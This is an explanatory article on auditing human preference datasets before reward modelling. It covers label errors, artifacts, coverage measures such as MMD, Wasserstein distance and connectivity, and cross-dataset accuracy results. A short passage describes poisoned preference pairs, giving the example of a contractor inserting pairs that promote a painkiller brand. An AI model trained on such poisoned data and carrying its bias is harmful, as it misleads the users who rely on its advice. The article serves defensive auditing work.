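# Finding Unrepresentative and Anomalous Examples in Human Preference Datasets Before Reward Modeling

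## Preference data, reward models and the faults an audit looks for

Each item in a preference dataset, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response someone chose and which they rejected. AI developers use these datasets to train reward models, which score responses. A higher score should mean that people would like the response better. The scores then guide the training of a language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

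Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. The data is therefore a proxy signal, as Lambert calls it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including unintended ones, and the language model then learns to produce those patterns. An audit is an inspection of the dataset before developers train the final reward model on it.

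### How a preference pair comes about

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

First comes a prompt $p$, often from a human annotator. Then one or more language models generate the candidate responses $r_A$ and $r_B$. Finally a person, or another AI model, supplies the label $y$, which is 1 if $r_A$ wins and 0 if $r_B$ does. Each step can go wrong while the other two go well. Eight public datasets show how differently people carry the steps out:

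- Anthropic HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers chatting with Anthropic's models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 118,000 comparisons in which the worker picked the more helpful reply, and 44,000 in which the worker tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one.
- For UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 do the scoring.
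- HelpSteer2 is small and expensive: Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, gathered 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and had at least three people rate every response.
- PKU-SafeRLHF covers 19 categories of harm. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, released 166,800 preference comparisons, some of them with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, holds 385,000 preferences over Reddit replies in 18 subject areas, by Stanford's count. The label comes from the forum's votes. A reply counts as preferred if it appeared later than its rival and still drew more support, because, as Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, explains, the later reply had less visibility.
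- PRISM records 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and a range of language models, often on controversial subjects. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.
- Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, prompted a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values.
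- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported over 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) over 3 million.

The effort put into each label varies widely between datasets. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means, and vetted them by spot-checking their writing instead of their choices. Wang and colleagues added annotators wherever the first three disagreed strongly, and excluded about half of the annotations they collected.

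The label that reaches the reward model carries little information, however much effort went into it. "Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the alternative shown, and Lambert notes that both responses in a pair may be correct, or both wrong. The label usually omits strength of preference too. Bai and colleagues let workers record how strongly they preferred a reply, but then dropped the weakest preferences and treated every remaining comparison as binary, with equal weight. An auditor reading such a file cannot tell a slight preference from a strong one.

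### From pairs to scores

Suppose a pharmacy chain is collecting preference pairs for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. In one prompt, a customer asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The annotator chooses response A, which warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, over response B, which tells the customer to go ahead.

Reward models learn from such a pair through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the chosen (winning) response and $y_l$ for the rejected (losing) one. In the notation that Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, use, the probability that $y_w$ wins is

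$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$ over the dataset, which makes the labels people gave as probable as possible.

Suppose that early in training the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model puts the probability of the annotator's choice at 0.69, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. The next training step widens the gap, and the strength of the update is proportional to $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. If the gap had already reached 3, the probability would be 0.95 and this factor only 0.05, since there is little left to learn from the pair.

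If the label on the same pair is reversed by mistake, the gap becomes −0.8, the probability 0.31, and the loss 1.17. The push is now 0.69 in the wrong direction. So for this pair, which the model already scores sensibly, the wrong label pushes more than twice as hard as the right one would.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, adding any function of the prompt to every score gives an equivalent reward model. An auditor therefore cannot compare a score of 1.2 under one prompt with a score of 0.4 under another, and has to work with the gaps between scores under the same prompt.

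The model also predicts that people will sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response. With a gap of 0.8, it predicts this in 31% of comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake. Bai and colleagues checked such predictions against held-out choices. The match was very close for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. A label that contradicts the scores is therefore weak evidence of an error when the gap is small, but worth rechecking when the gap is large.

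### Four faults

A label is wrong if the annotator, or careful annotators following the same instructions, would reverse it on review. For example, someone at the pharmacy at the end of a long shift might mistakenly click the response that says to go ahead with the ibuprofen.

An artifact is a regularity in the labels or responses that predicts the choice but is not what the dataset was meant to teach. Say the pharmacy gets most of its better answers from a large model that happens to end each reply with "Stay healthy!", and most of its worse ones from a small model that does not. Every single label may be right. Training can still lower the loss by raising the score of anything that ends in the slogan. (Length is the best-known artifact in real datasets.)

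A poisoned item is a preference pair that someone has deliberately inserted or relabelled to change what the reward model learns. For example, a labelling contractor with a side deal to promote a brand of painkiller might add 300 pairs in which the chosen response recommends it.

A coverage gap is a kind of prompt, response or comparison that matters in use but is rare or absent in the dataset. For example, the pharmacy's prompts all come from adults asking about themselves, and no pair concerns a child's dose. Some gaps are deliberate. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because their annotators could not judge them. This was sensible, but it leaves a gap for anyone who wants a reward model for code.

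A dataset can also include a prompt but lack some of the replies people would want to it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model that generates the candidates rarely writes the religious reply, annotators almost never get to choose between the two, and adding more labels to the same candidates will not show which annotators would prefer it.

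Whether a label is wrong depends on the instructions, which is why the definition compares annotators "following the same instructions". Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and one response gives a usable plan while the other refuses. An annotator told to pick the more helpful response should choose the plan, and one told to pick the less harmful response should choose the refusal. Ji and colleagues collected the two judgments separately for this sort of reason, and a conflict between a pair's two labels is not an error. When annotators disagree under a single instruction, it is less clear whether any of them made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2, they kept responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by up to two points on a five-point scale, reasoning that some of the difference reflects taste rather than misunderstanding.

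### Rare items and wrong items

Several audit methods flag whatever is unusual. But unusual and faulty are different properties, and they come apart in both directions.

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons written by people and found three on which a model was confidently wrong. In each, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one sounded thorough but contained misleading information. The worst case was a polished but inaccurate explanation of how US presidential elections work. They suggest the likely reason is that the training data contained only responses written by models, and so nothing like these answers. If one such pair had been in the training set with the right label, it would have been far from all the other examples, and a filter that drops outliers would have deleted the only sound example of its kind.

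Faults can also be common in a dataset. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest pattern in LMArena votes is a preference against refusals. A response that refuses the user's request has a win rate 31 percentage points lower, and refusals feature in 16% of the comparisons. In many of these pairs, one model correctly declined a toxic request and the visitor voted for the other model's unsafe answer. For a developer who wants a model that declines toxic requests, these votes are a large artifact. But the pairs are not outliers, and the votes are probably not wrong labels, since the visitors would presumably vote the same way again.

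Wrong labels can also be common. In the half of HH-RLHF where workers tried to provoke the model, they picked the more harmful reply, so anyone training a reward model for harmlessness must label that reply as rejected. A script that skipped this step would mislabel about 44,000 pairs, and each would have many similar neighbours with the same error.

### How a pair becomes a point

Most audit methods measure distances, so they need each pair represented as numbers. Auditors usually use text embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a pretrained model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An auditor can embed the prompt as $e_x$ and the two responses as $e_w$ and $e_l$, then use these embeddings to represent the pair in several ways.

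The prompt embedding alone locates the pair by topic. This is enough to find out that nobody asked about children's doses, but it leaves out the responses. Comparing the two response embeddings measures how much the responses differ. Shen and colleagues did this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, and found that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs with near-identical responses than UltraFeedback. Subtracting one response embedding from the other gives the embedding difference, which locates the pair by the way in which its responses differ. Movva and colleagues found that this difference predicted people's choices better than the two embeddings concatenated. Adding the prompt embedding did not consistently improve the predictions. They suggest this may be because a response usually repeats the important details of its prompt.

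The fourth representation is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change the pair would make to a reward model's parameters. In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. The gradient of the loss is then $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,v$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $v = e_w - e_l$ is the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected response's.

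Each of these can change when someone reverses the label, because the chosen and rejected responses swap places and $v$ becomes $e_l - e_w = -v$. The table shows the effect for the pharmacy's pair, which has a gap of 0.8.

| Representation | Label as given | Label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | $e_x$ | $e_x$ |
| Cosine similarity of the responses | $\cos(e_w, e_l)$ | the same |
| Length of the embedding difference | length of $v$ | the same |
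| Embedding difference, chosen minus rejected | $v$ | $-v$ |
| Reward gap | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Gradient (weighted-sum reward model) | $-0.31\,v$ | $0.69\,v$ |

The representations in the first three rows leave out the label. A correctly labelled pair and the same pair with its label reversed therefore get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. If labelling errors fall on pairs at random, a detector built this way has an expected AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random faulty item above a random sound one.) In practice, errors are not quite random. Shen and colleagues note from earlier work that annotators agree less often when two responses are close in quality, so similarity may help to show where mistakes are likely, but it cannot show which labels to reverse.

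An auditor can easily lose the preference label by accident. Movva and colleagues randomly swap responses A and B before their analysis, a sound precaution against position effects, and keep the label in a separate column. If an auditor computes $e_A - e_B$ from such data without using that column, the signs of the differences do not show which response was preferred. Even an auditor who orients $v$ correctly loses its sign by measuring only distance from the origin, which is the same for $v$ and $-v$.

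Keeping the sign is necessary, but it helps only if the sound pairs tend to point the same way. An embedding might have just two coordinates, one for how clearly a response warns of risks and one for its length. If the pharmacy's annotators nearly always prefer the clearer warning, sound pairs have differences like (0.8, 0.1) or (0.7, −0.2), and a reversed pair at (−0.8, −0.1) stands out. But a customer who asks how many tablets come in a pack wants a short answer, while one who asks how to come off a drug gradually wants a long one. Sound pairs therefore point both ways along the length coordinate, so a reversed pair doesn't stand out there. Detecting it requires the prompt as well, or a model that has learned which kind of answer suits each prompt.

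### What an audit needs

Audit methods differ in how much they require before they can start. Some need only the text and the labels. They include counting words, finding duplicates, searching for a suspicious phrase, and tabulating how often the longer response wins. These checks take little computation and are easy to understand, but they find only faults that someone thought to look for.

A larger group of methods needs a pretrained embedding. It includes maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions; the selection of prototypes (real examples that represent the dataset) and criticisms (real examples that the prototypes represent poorly); distance-based outlier scores; and some forms of automatic feature discovery. Some of this work can be done before labeling, because the prompts and responses are already available. But the embedding model was not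 trained on the preferences in question, so a difference that decides the annotator's choice may barely change the embedding. As a rough indication of how much is lost, a small set of readable features that Movva and colleagues extracted from embedding differences achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels across their datasets.

Reward gaps, gradients and influence functions all require a provisional reward model, so an auditor has to train or borrow one before using these methods to check data for the final reward model. Influence functions estimate how giving one training item more weight would change the model's loss on chosen test items. The provisional model need not be large. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues got 68.6% accuracy from a reward model with 3 billion parameters and 68.7% from one with 8 billion.

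The harder problem is choosing what data to train the provisional model on. If it is trained on the dataset under audit, it learns from the wrong labels, the artifacts and any poison, and its scores will partly agree with them. If it is trained on other data, it reflects other annotators' preferences, and a label that contradicts its scores may only mean that two groups of people want different things. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, so that they could use one to check a language model trained against the other. An auditor can partly solve the problem by splitting the data in the same way and scoring each half with the model trained on the other. Neither model can then have memorised the individual labels it is used to check, but both can still learn an artifact that runs through the whole dataset.

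## Measuring how well a preference dataset covers its target

A dataset can cover one target well and another badly. Every measure of coverage compares the preference pairs with a second sample, so the auditor first has to decide where that sample comes from.

### Representative of what?

The pharmacy chain could compare its pairs with the prompts that customers will send. If the chatbot is already running, its logs supply a sample. Before launch, the auditor needs a stand-in, such as questions that customers have emailed to pharmacists, although people may write differently to a pharmacist than to a chatbot. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the term "prompt shift" for a difference between the distribution of labelled prompts, $\rho_{\text{label}}$, and the distribution of prompts in use, $\rho$.

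The auditor could instead compare the labelled responses with the output of the policy, the language model that the reward model will help train. During training, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, which may differ from anything the annotators saw. The pharmacy's dataset could therefore match its customers' questions exactly and still contain no labelled answers like the ones its chatbot writes.

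The target could also be a population of raters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and demographics among the things that change people's judgments. Suppose pharmacists label all the pairs and prefer answers that list every side effect, while customers would have chosen the short ones. The prompts and responses could still match their targets perfectly, so comparing texts would not reveal the problem. To find it, the auditor needs records of who the raters were, as in PRISM, or new labels from customers on the same pairs.

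### Distances between two samples

The simplest measure of coverage requires only categories. For example, an auditor could sort the prompts from a general-purpose dataset and a sample from the target into chat, safety and code.

| Category | Dataset | Target | Half the absolute difference | Target share ÷ dataset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Safety | 38% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.53 |
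| Code | 2% | 40% | 0.19 | 20 |

The total variation distance is the sum of the fourth column:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=\tfrac12(0.20+0.18+0.38)=0.38$$

To match the target, the developer would have to replace 38% of the dataset with prompts from other categories. Half of the distance comes from code. (That has to be so whenever only one category is short, because the surpluses elsewhere add up to the same amount.)

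The distance depends on how the categories are drawn. Splitting a category can raise the distance but never lower it, so coarse categories can hide a gap. For example, if "chat" includes medical questions and the dataset has none about children, the table won't show that these are missing.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids categories by using a kernel $k$, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings. In the form that *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives,

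$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(X,X')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)]+\mathbb E[k(Y,Y')]$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the dataset and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the target. If the two distributions are the same, items are on average as similar to members of the other sample as to members of their own, and the expression is zero. MMD is also the largest difference in average value that any function in a certain class, limited in size by the kernel, can have between the two distributions. (The function that reaches this maximum, the witness function, helps to locate the difference, as the next section explains.)

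MMD depends heavily on the embedding. With a kernel that equals 1 for two prompts in the same category and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD for the dataset above is $0.20^2+0.18^2+0.38^2=0.217$. If the embedding model barely distinguishes code from chat and gives them a similarity of 0.9, the squared MMD falls to 0.080. The dataset is just as short of code as before, but its surplus of chat now offsets part of that shortage in the calculation.

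With real embeddings, auditors often use the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, whose bandwidth $\ell$ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. When $\ell$ is much larger than the distances in the data, the squared MMD is approximately $\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2/\ell^2$, where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the average embeddings. A dataset of very easy and very hard questions could then appear to match a target of moderately difficult ones, because their averages could be close. When $\ell$ is tiny, each item counts as similar only to its near-duplicates, and the estimate depends mostly on chance.

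A common compromise is to set the bandwidth $\ell$ to the median distance between items. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites an earlier finding that raising $\ell$ above the median doesn't change the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Based on the approximation above, this should hold for shifts in the average, but probably not for differences that leave the average unchanged.

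Briol, Barp and colleagues (2019) note in *Statistical Inference for Generative Models with Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that, with a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When MMD is computed on embeddings, this guarantee applies to the embeddings, not the text. If the embedding model maps a safe dose and a dangerous one to nearly the same point, no kernel will recover the distinction.

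The Wasserstein distance, also called the optimal transport distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from point $i$ in the dataset to point $j$ in the target, and $c_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The plan $T$ must use up all the dataset's mass and fill all the target's. If code lies at distance 0.5 from chat and 1 from safety, the optimal plan moves 0.20 from chat and 0.18 from safety to code, and the amounts times their distances sum to $0.20\times0.5+0.18\times1=0.28$. An auditor can use the plan to see which surplus would fill which shortage.

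Because the Wasserstein distance requires moving all the data, a few distant outliers can inflate it. If 1% of the dataset is garbled text at a distance of 20 from any real prompt, that text adds about 0.2 to the distance. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward model training, where the same requirement forces noisy preferences into a match and biases the result. A few extreme points can change MMD much less when it uses a Gaussian kernel, because the kernel never exceeds 1. Briol and colleagues also found MMD more robust than the Wasserstein distance in several settings when fitting simulators to data.

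Developers have also used transport distances to choose data. *RoVRM* (2024) describes a reward model for tasks that combine images and text. Its developers used transport distances between gradients to select the text-only preference pairs that should transfer most easily.

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell dataset items from target items. The auditor mixes equal numbers of both, trains a classifier to guess each item's source, and measures its accuracy on held-out items. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can beat 50% except by luck. In the worked example, the best rule based on categories is to guess "target" for code and "dataset" for everything else. This rule correctly classifies 98% of dataset items and 40% of target items, for an average accuracy of 69%. In general, the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. A real classifier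 may fall short of this, so an accuracy near 50% can result from either matching samples or a weak classifier.

### How many items, and how large a distance?

Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the measured MMD between them is usually above zero. If an auditor draws two sets of 100 prompts from the target in the table and applies the simple category kernel, the squared MMD will average 0.013, or a distance of about 0.11. With 10,000 prompts in each set, the distance is about 0.011. The usual unbiased estimator removes this upward bias by leaving out comparisons of an item with itself, but it still varies from sample to sample.

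The auditor can check whether a distance is larger than expected by chance by pooling the two samples, shuffling them into two new groups many times, and recording the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that the rejection threshold typically depends on sample size.

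For preference data, whether the dataset differs from its target at all is often the wrong question. With 10,000 held-out items, a classifier that scores 51% is two standard errors above chance, but the difference it found may be trivial. With 50 items, the test can miss a serious shortage of a rare prompt type. An auditor who wants positive evidence of a match should choose a tolerable distance in advance and test whether the true distance is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) discusses tests of this kind.

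These distances don't use the labels, so they can't show whether the labels are right, however large the sample. If someone reversed every label in the worked example, the total variation distance would still be 0.38. An auditor could use the labels by comparing embedding differences (chosen minus rejected) with those from a trusted sample. Reversing the labels would then usually change the result, but so would a different mix of prompts or raters with different tastes. A single distance for 10,000 pairs also doesn't identify which pairs to recheck.

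### When a small share matters more than a large one

Total variation counts a missing percentage point the same way wherever it falls. A reward model's errors may not follow that pattern, and Tang and colleagues derive a bound that weights shortages differently. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution of its training data, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Then its average error on the policy's responses is at most $C\varepsilon$, where the coverage coefficient $C$ is no larger than a factor for prompts times a factor for the policy. The prompt factor is

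$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_x\frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}$$

For the worked example this gives $\sqrt{0.27+0.11+8.00}=2.9$. Code contributes 96% of the sum under the root but only half of the total variation distance. If the developer replaces some chat and safety prompts with code, so that the shares become 55%, 35% and 10%, total variation falls only from 0.38 to 0.30, while the prompt factor halves to 1.4. If the dataset had no code at all, the factor would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

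Tang and colleagues prove this bound but do not test it on real reward models, and actual errors may fall well below it. An auditor also cannot compute $C\varepsilon$ directly, because calculating $\varepsilon$ requires the true rewards, which pairwise labels do not usually reveal. Still, the formula supports checking the ratio in the last column of the table as well as the difference, because a twentyfold shortage may do more harm than a larger surplus.

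### Connectivity: can the data tell two reward models apart?

A dataset can contain the right prompts and still lack the right comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure called connectivity that takes both into account. Let $f$ and $g$ be two reward models from a class $\mathcal H$, and write $\Delta f$ for the gap between the scores that $f$ gives to two responses. The version they use on real datasets is

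$$\lambda(P,Q)=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{Q}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

where $P$ is the distribution of pairs in the dataset and $Q$ the distribution of pairs on which the developer wants the reward model to work. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between the two models on the dataset, and the denominator is their disagreement on the target. The infimum picks out the two models for which this ratio is lowest. If connectivity is near zero, two reward models exist that nearly agree on every pair in the dataset and conflict in use, and training has almost no basis for choosing between them.

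For a reward model that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$. Here $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the averages of $vv^\top$ over the dataset and the target, and $v$ is the difference between the embeddings of a pair's two responses.

Suppose the pharmacy's embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates, one for how clearly an answer warns of risks and one for whether its dose suits a child. Along the first, the average squared difference between responses is 1 both in the dataset and in use. Along the second, it is 0.5 in use but only 0.01 in the dataset, because annotators rarely compared answers that differed in this way. The ratios of dataset to use are 1 and 0.02. Connectivity is the smaller ratio, 0.02, and adding more pairs that differ only in how clearly they warn of risks would not raise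 it.

Like the distances above, connectivity cannot detect wrong labels, because $vv^\top$ is the same for $v$ and $-v$. A developer can therefore compute connectivity before paying for any labels.

Pukdee and colleagues then connect this quantity to accuracy. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the true gap, which they call the margin. For any threshold $k$, accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs whose margin reaches $k$, minus the share whose estimation error reaches $k$. Low connectivity lets the estimation error grow. With a few constants collected into $c$, which shrinks as the dataset gets larger, the bound is

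$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\sup_{k>0}\Big[\Pr_Q\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big)-\frac{c}{k^2\lambda}\Big]$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward function. Say 90% of target pairs have a margin of at least 1, and $c=0.001$. With connectivity of 0.02, taking $k=1$ guarantees 85% accuracy. With connectivity of 0.002 the same calculation guarantees only 40%, which is worse than guessing. This version of the bound assumes that the labels come from a Bradley-Terry model with score $r^*$, and that the class $\mathcal H$ contains $r^*$. Systematic labelling errors would break the first assumption.

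Even unlimited data needs the right mix of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a reward model cannot represent the preferences exactly, training finds the best overall fit, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an extreme case for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

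Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reward model with a single parameter $\theta$ scores them $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Training raises $\theta$ to fit them, which ranks the second response last, although it is the best. This error comes from the imbalance in the comparisons and the model's single parameter, since the labels are correct and there is enough data.

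### Does connectivity predict accuracy?

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data, where they knew the true rewards. They used 16 random items as both prompts and responses, kept the reward function fixed, and varied how they drew the rejected responses. Connectivity was 0.03 when the rejected responses were nearly always the lowest-scoring items and 0.006 when they were nearly always the highest-scoring. It peaked at about 4 between these extremes. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

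They attribute this asymmetry to the worst-case definition of connectivity. When connectivity is low, some reward functions are hard to learn, but the true one may not be among them. That would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, but not poor accuracy despite high connectivity. Small margins are a more likely reason for the poor accuracy, as another of their experiments suggests. When they chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity, accuracy improved only if they had scaled up the true rewards enough to make the margins large.

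For each of four real datasets, they trained a weighted-sum reward model on 10,000 pairs, using frozen embeddings from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
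| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues read the table as support for both terms of the bound. The two safety-focused datasets have low connectivity to a general-purpose test set and do worst. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, and comes second. UltraFeedback does best, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity.

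The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on only four datasets. The rank correlation between connectivity and accuracy is 0.6, and a random ordering of four items would give a correlation at least that high about one time in five. The theory also predicts that HH-RLHF should have higher accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, because it has larger margins and almost four times the connectivity, but its accuracy is 0.8 points lower. That difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the two may be tied.

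The comparison also favours UltraFeedback, which is both a training source and the test distribution. Its lead may come from familiar prompts, response styles or labelling habits, and the experiment cannot separate these from connectivity or margin. "Accuracy" here means agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2, not with people, so a dataset scores higher if its labels happen to reflect the same preferences as that model's training data.

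The absolute values are also puzzling. Under Pukdee and colleagues' definition, connectivity is 1 when the training and test distributions are identical, yet they measured 0.0009 for UltraFeedback against its own test set. Finite samples may be part of the reason, because an embedding of this kind has thousands of coordinates and the smallest eigenvalue depends on the direction that the sampled training pairs happen to cover worst. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to compare connectivity values within one experiment than to look for a threshold for adequate coverage.

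The bound concerns the true margin, which nobody knows for real preferences, so the table reports the gaps that the trained reward models assigned. An auditor can get these gaps only after training a reward model, and they partly reflect the scale of its scores. Computing connectivity requires only embeddings. Pukdee and colleagues point out that connectivity under a weighted-sum model is an upper limit for richer models, because if two weighted sums can agree on the data and conflict on the target, so can two models from a larger class that contains them. A low value in this test is therefore a warning for richer models too, but a high value might not hold for them.

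### What happens when reward models change datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly how much a mismatch harms performance, though they did not measure connectivity. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Within each group, they trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on all three, without adapting them to the new data.

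The study mainly concerns weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels data for a larger one. But Le and colleagues also trained the larger models directly on the original labels, and those results are the most useful for judging coverage, since they leave out the small model's mistakes. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the helpfulness datasets, the accuracies were:

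| Training data | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model is right on 79% of held-out pairs from its own source, a later relative of HelpSteer2, but on only 61% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. A developer who tested only on pairs from the model's own source would not see this drop.

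Across all six datasets and two families of models, a reward model trained on another dataset scored on average 5.22 points below one trained on the target. Replacing the original labels with a small model's labels in the usual way lowered the score by only a further 1.15 points. So in this study the choice of dataset mattered considerably more than a large drop in labeller quality.

However, the average combines a loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness with one of 2.0 for harmlessness, calculated from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs, mismatched training data did better than matching data. A Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself got 89.3%, compared with 92.6% for one trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data and 96.5% for one trained on RAIL, a dataset with labels based on responsible-AI criteria. Distance from the target can't explain this result,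 because the matching dataset is the closest by any measure.

Le and colleagues don't attribute the losses to a single cause, because the datasets differ in too many ways. Prompts average 565 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. The preferred response is longer in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs but only 34% of RAIL pairs. The labels come from single binary choices in one dataset, from graded judgments by several annotators in another, and from GPT-4 in a third.

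MMD on prompts or responses could detect differences in text, but not in labelling policy. To separate the two, a researcher could have several groups of annotators label the same pairs under different instructions, and have one group label several sets of pairs under the same instructions.

### Why measured coverage expires

Suppose the audit goes well, and the dataset matches both the customers' prompts and the policy's current responses. Training then changes the policy, because its purpose is to make high-scoring responses more common. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the penalty, the ideal outcome of training is

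$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's answers recommend a brand-name drug over a cheaper equivalent, and that the reward model scores these answers 0.5 higher than the rest. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies their odds by $e^5\approx148$, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. This does no harm if customers prefer such answers, but if the extra 0.5 is a mistake, the policy now makes that mistake 60 times as often. An audit of the original responses would have shown good coverage overall and given the auditors little reason to look closely at this 1%.

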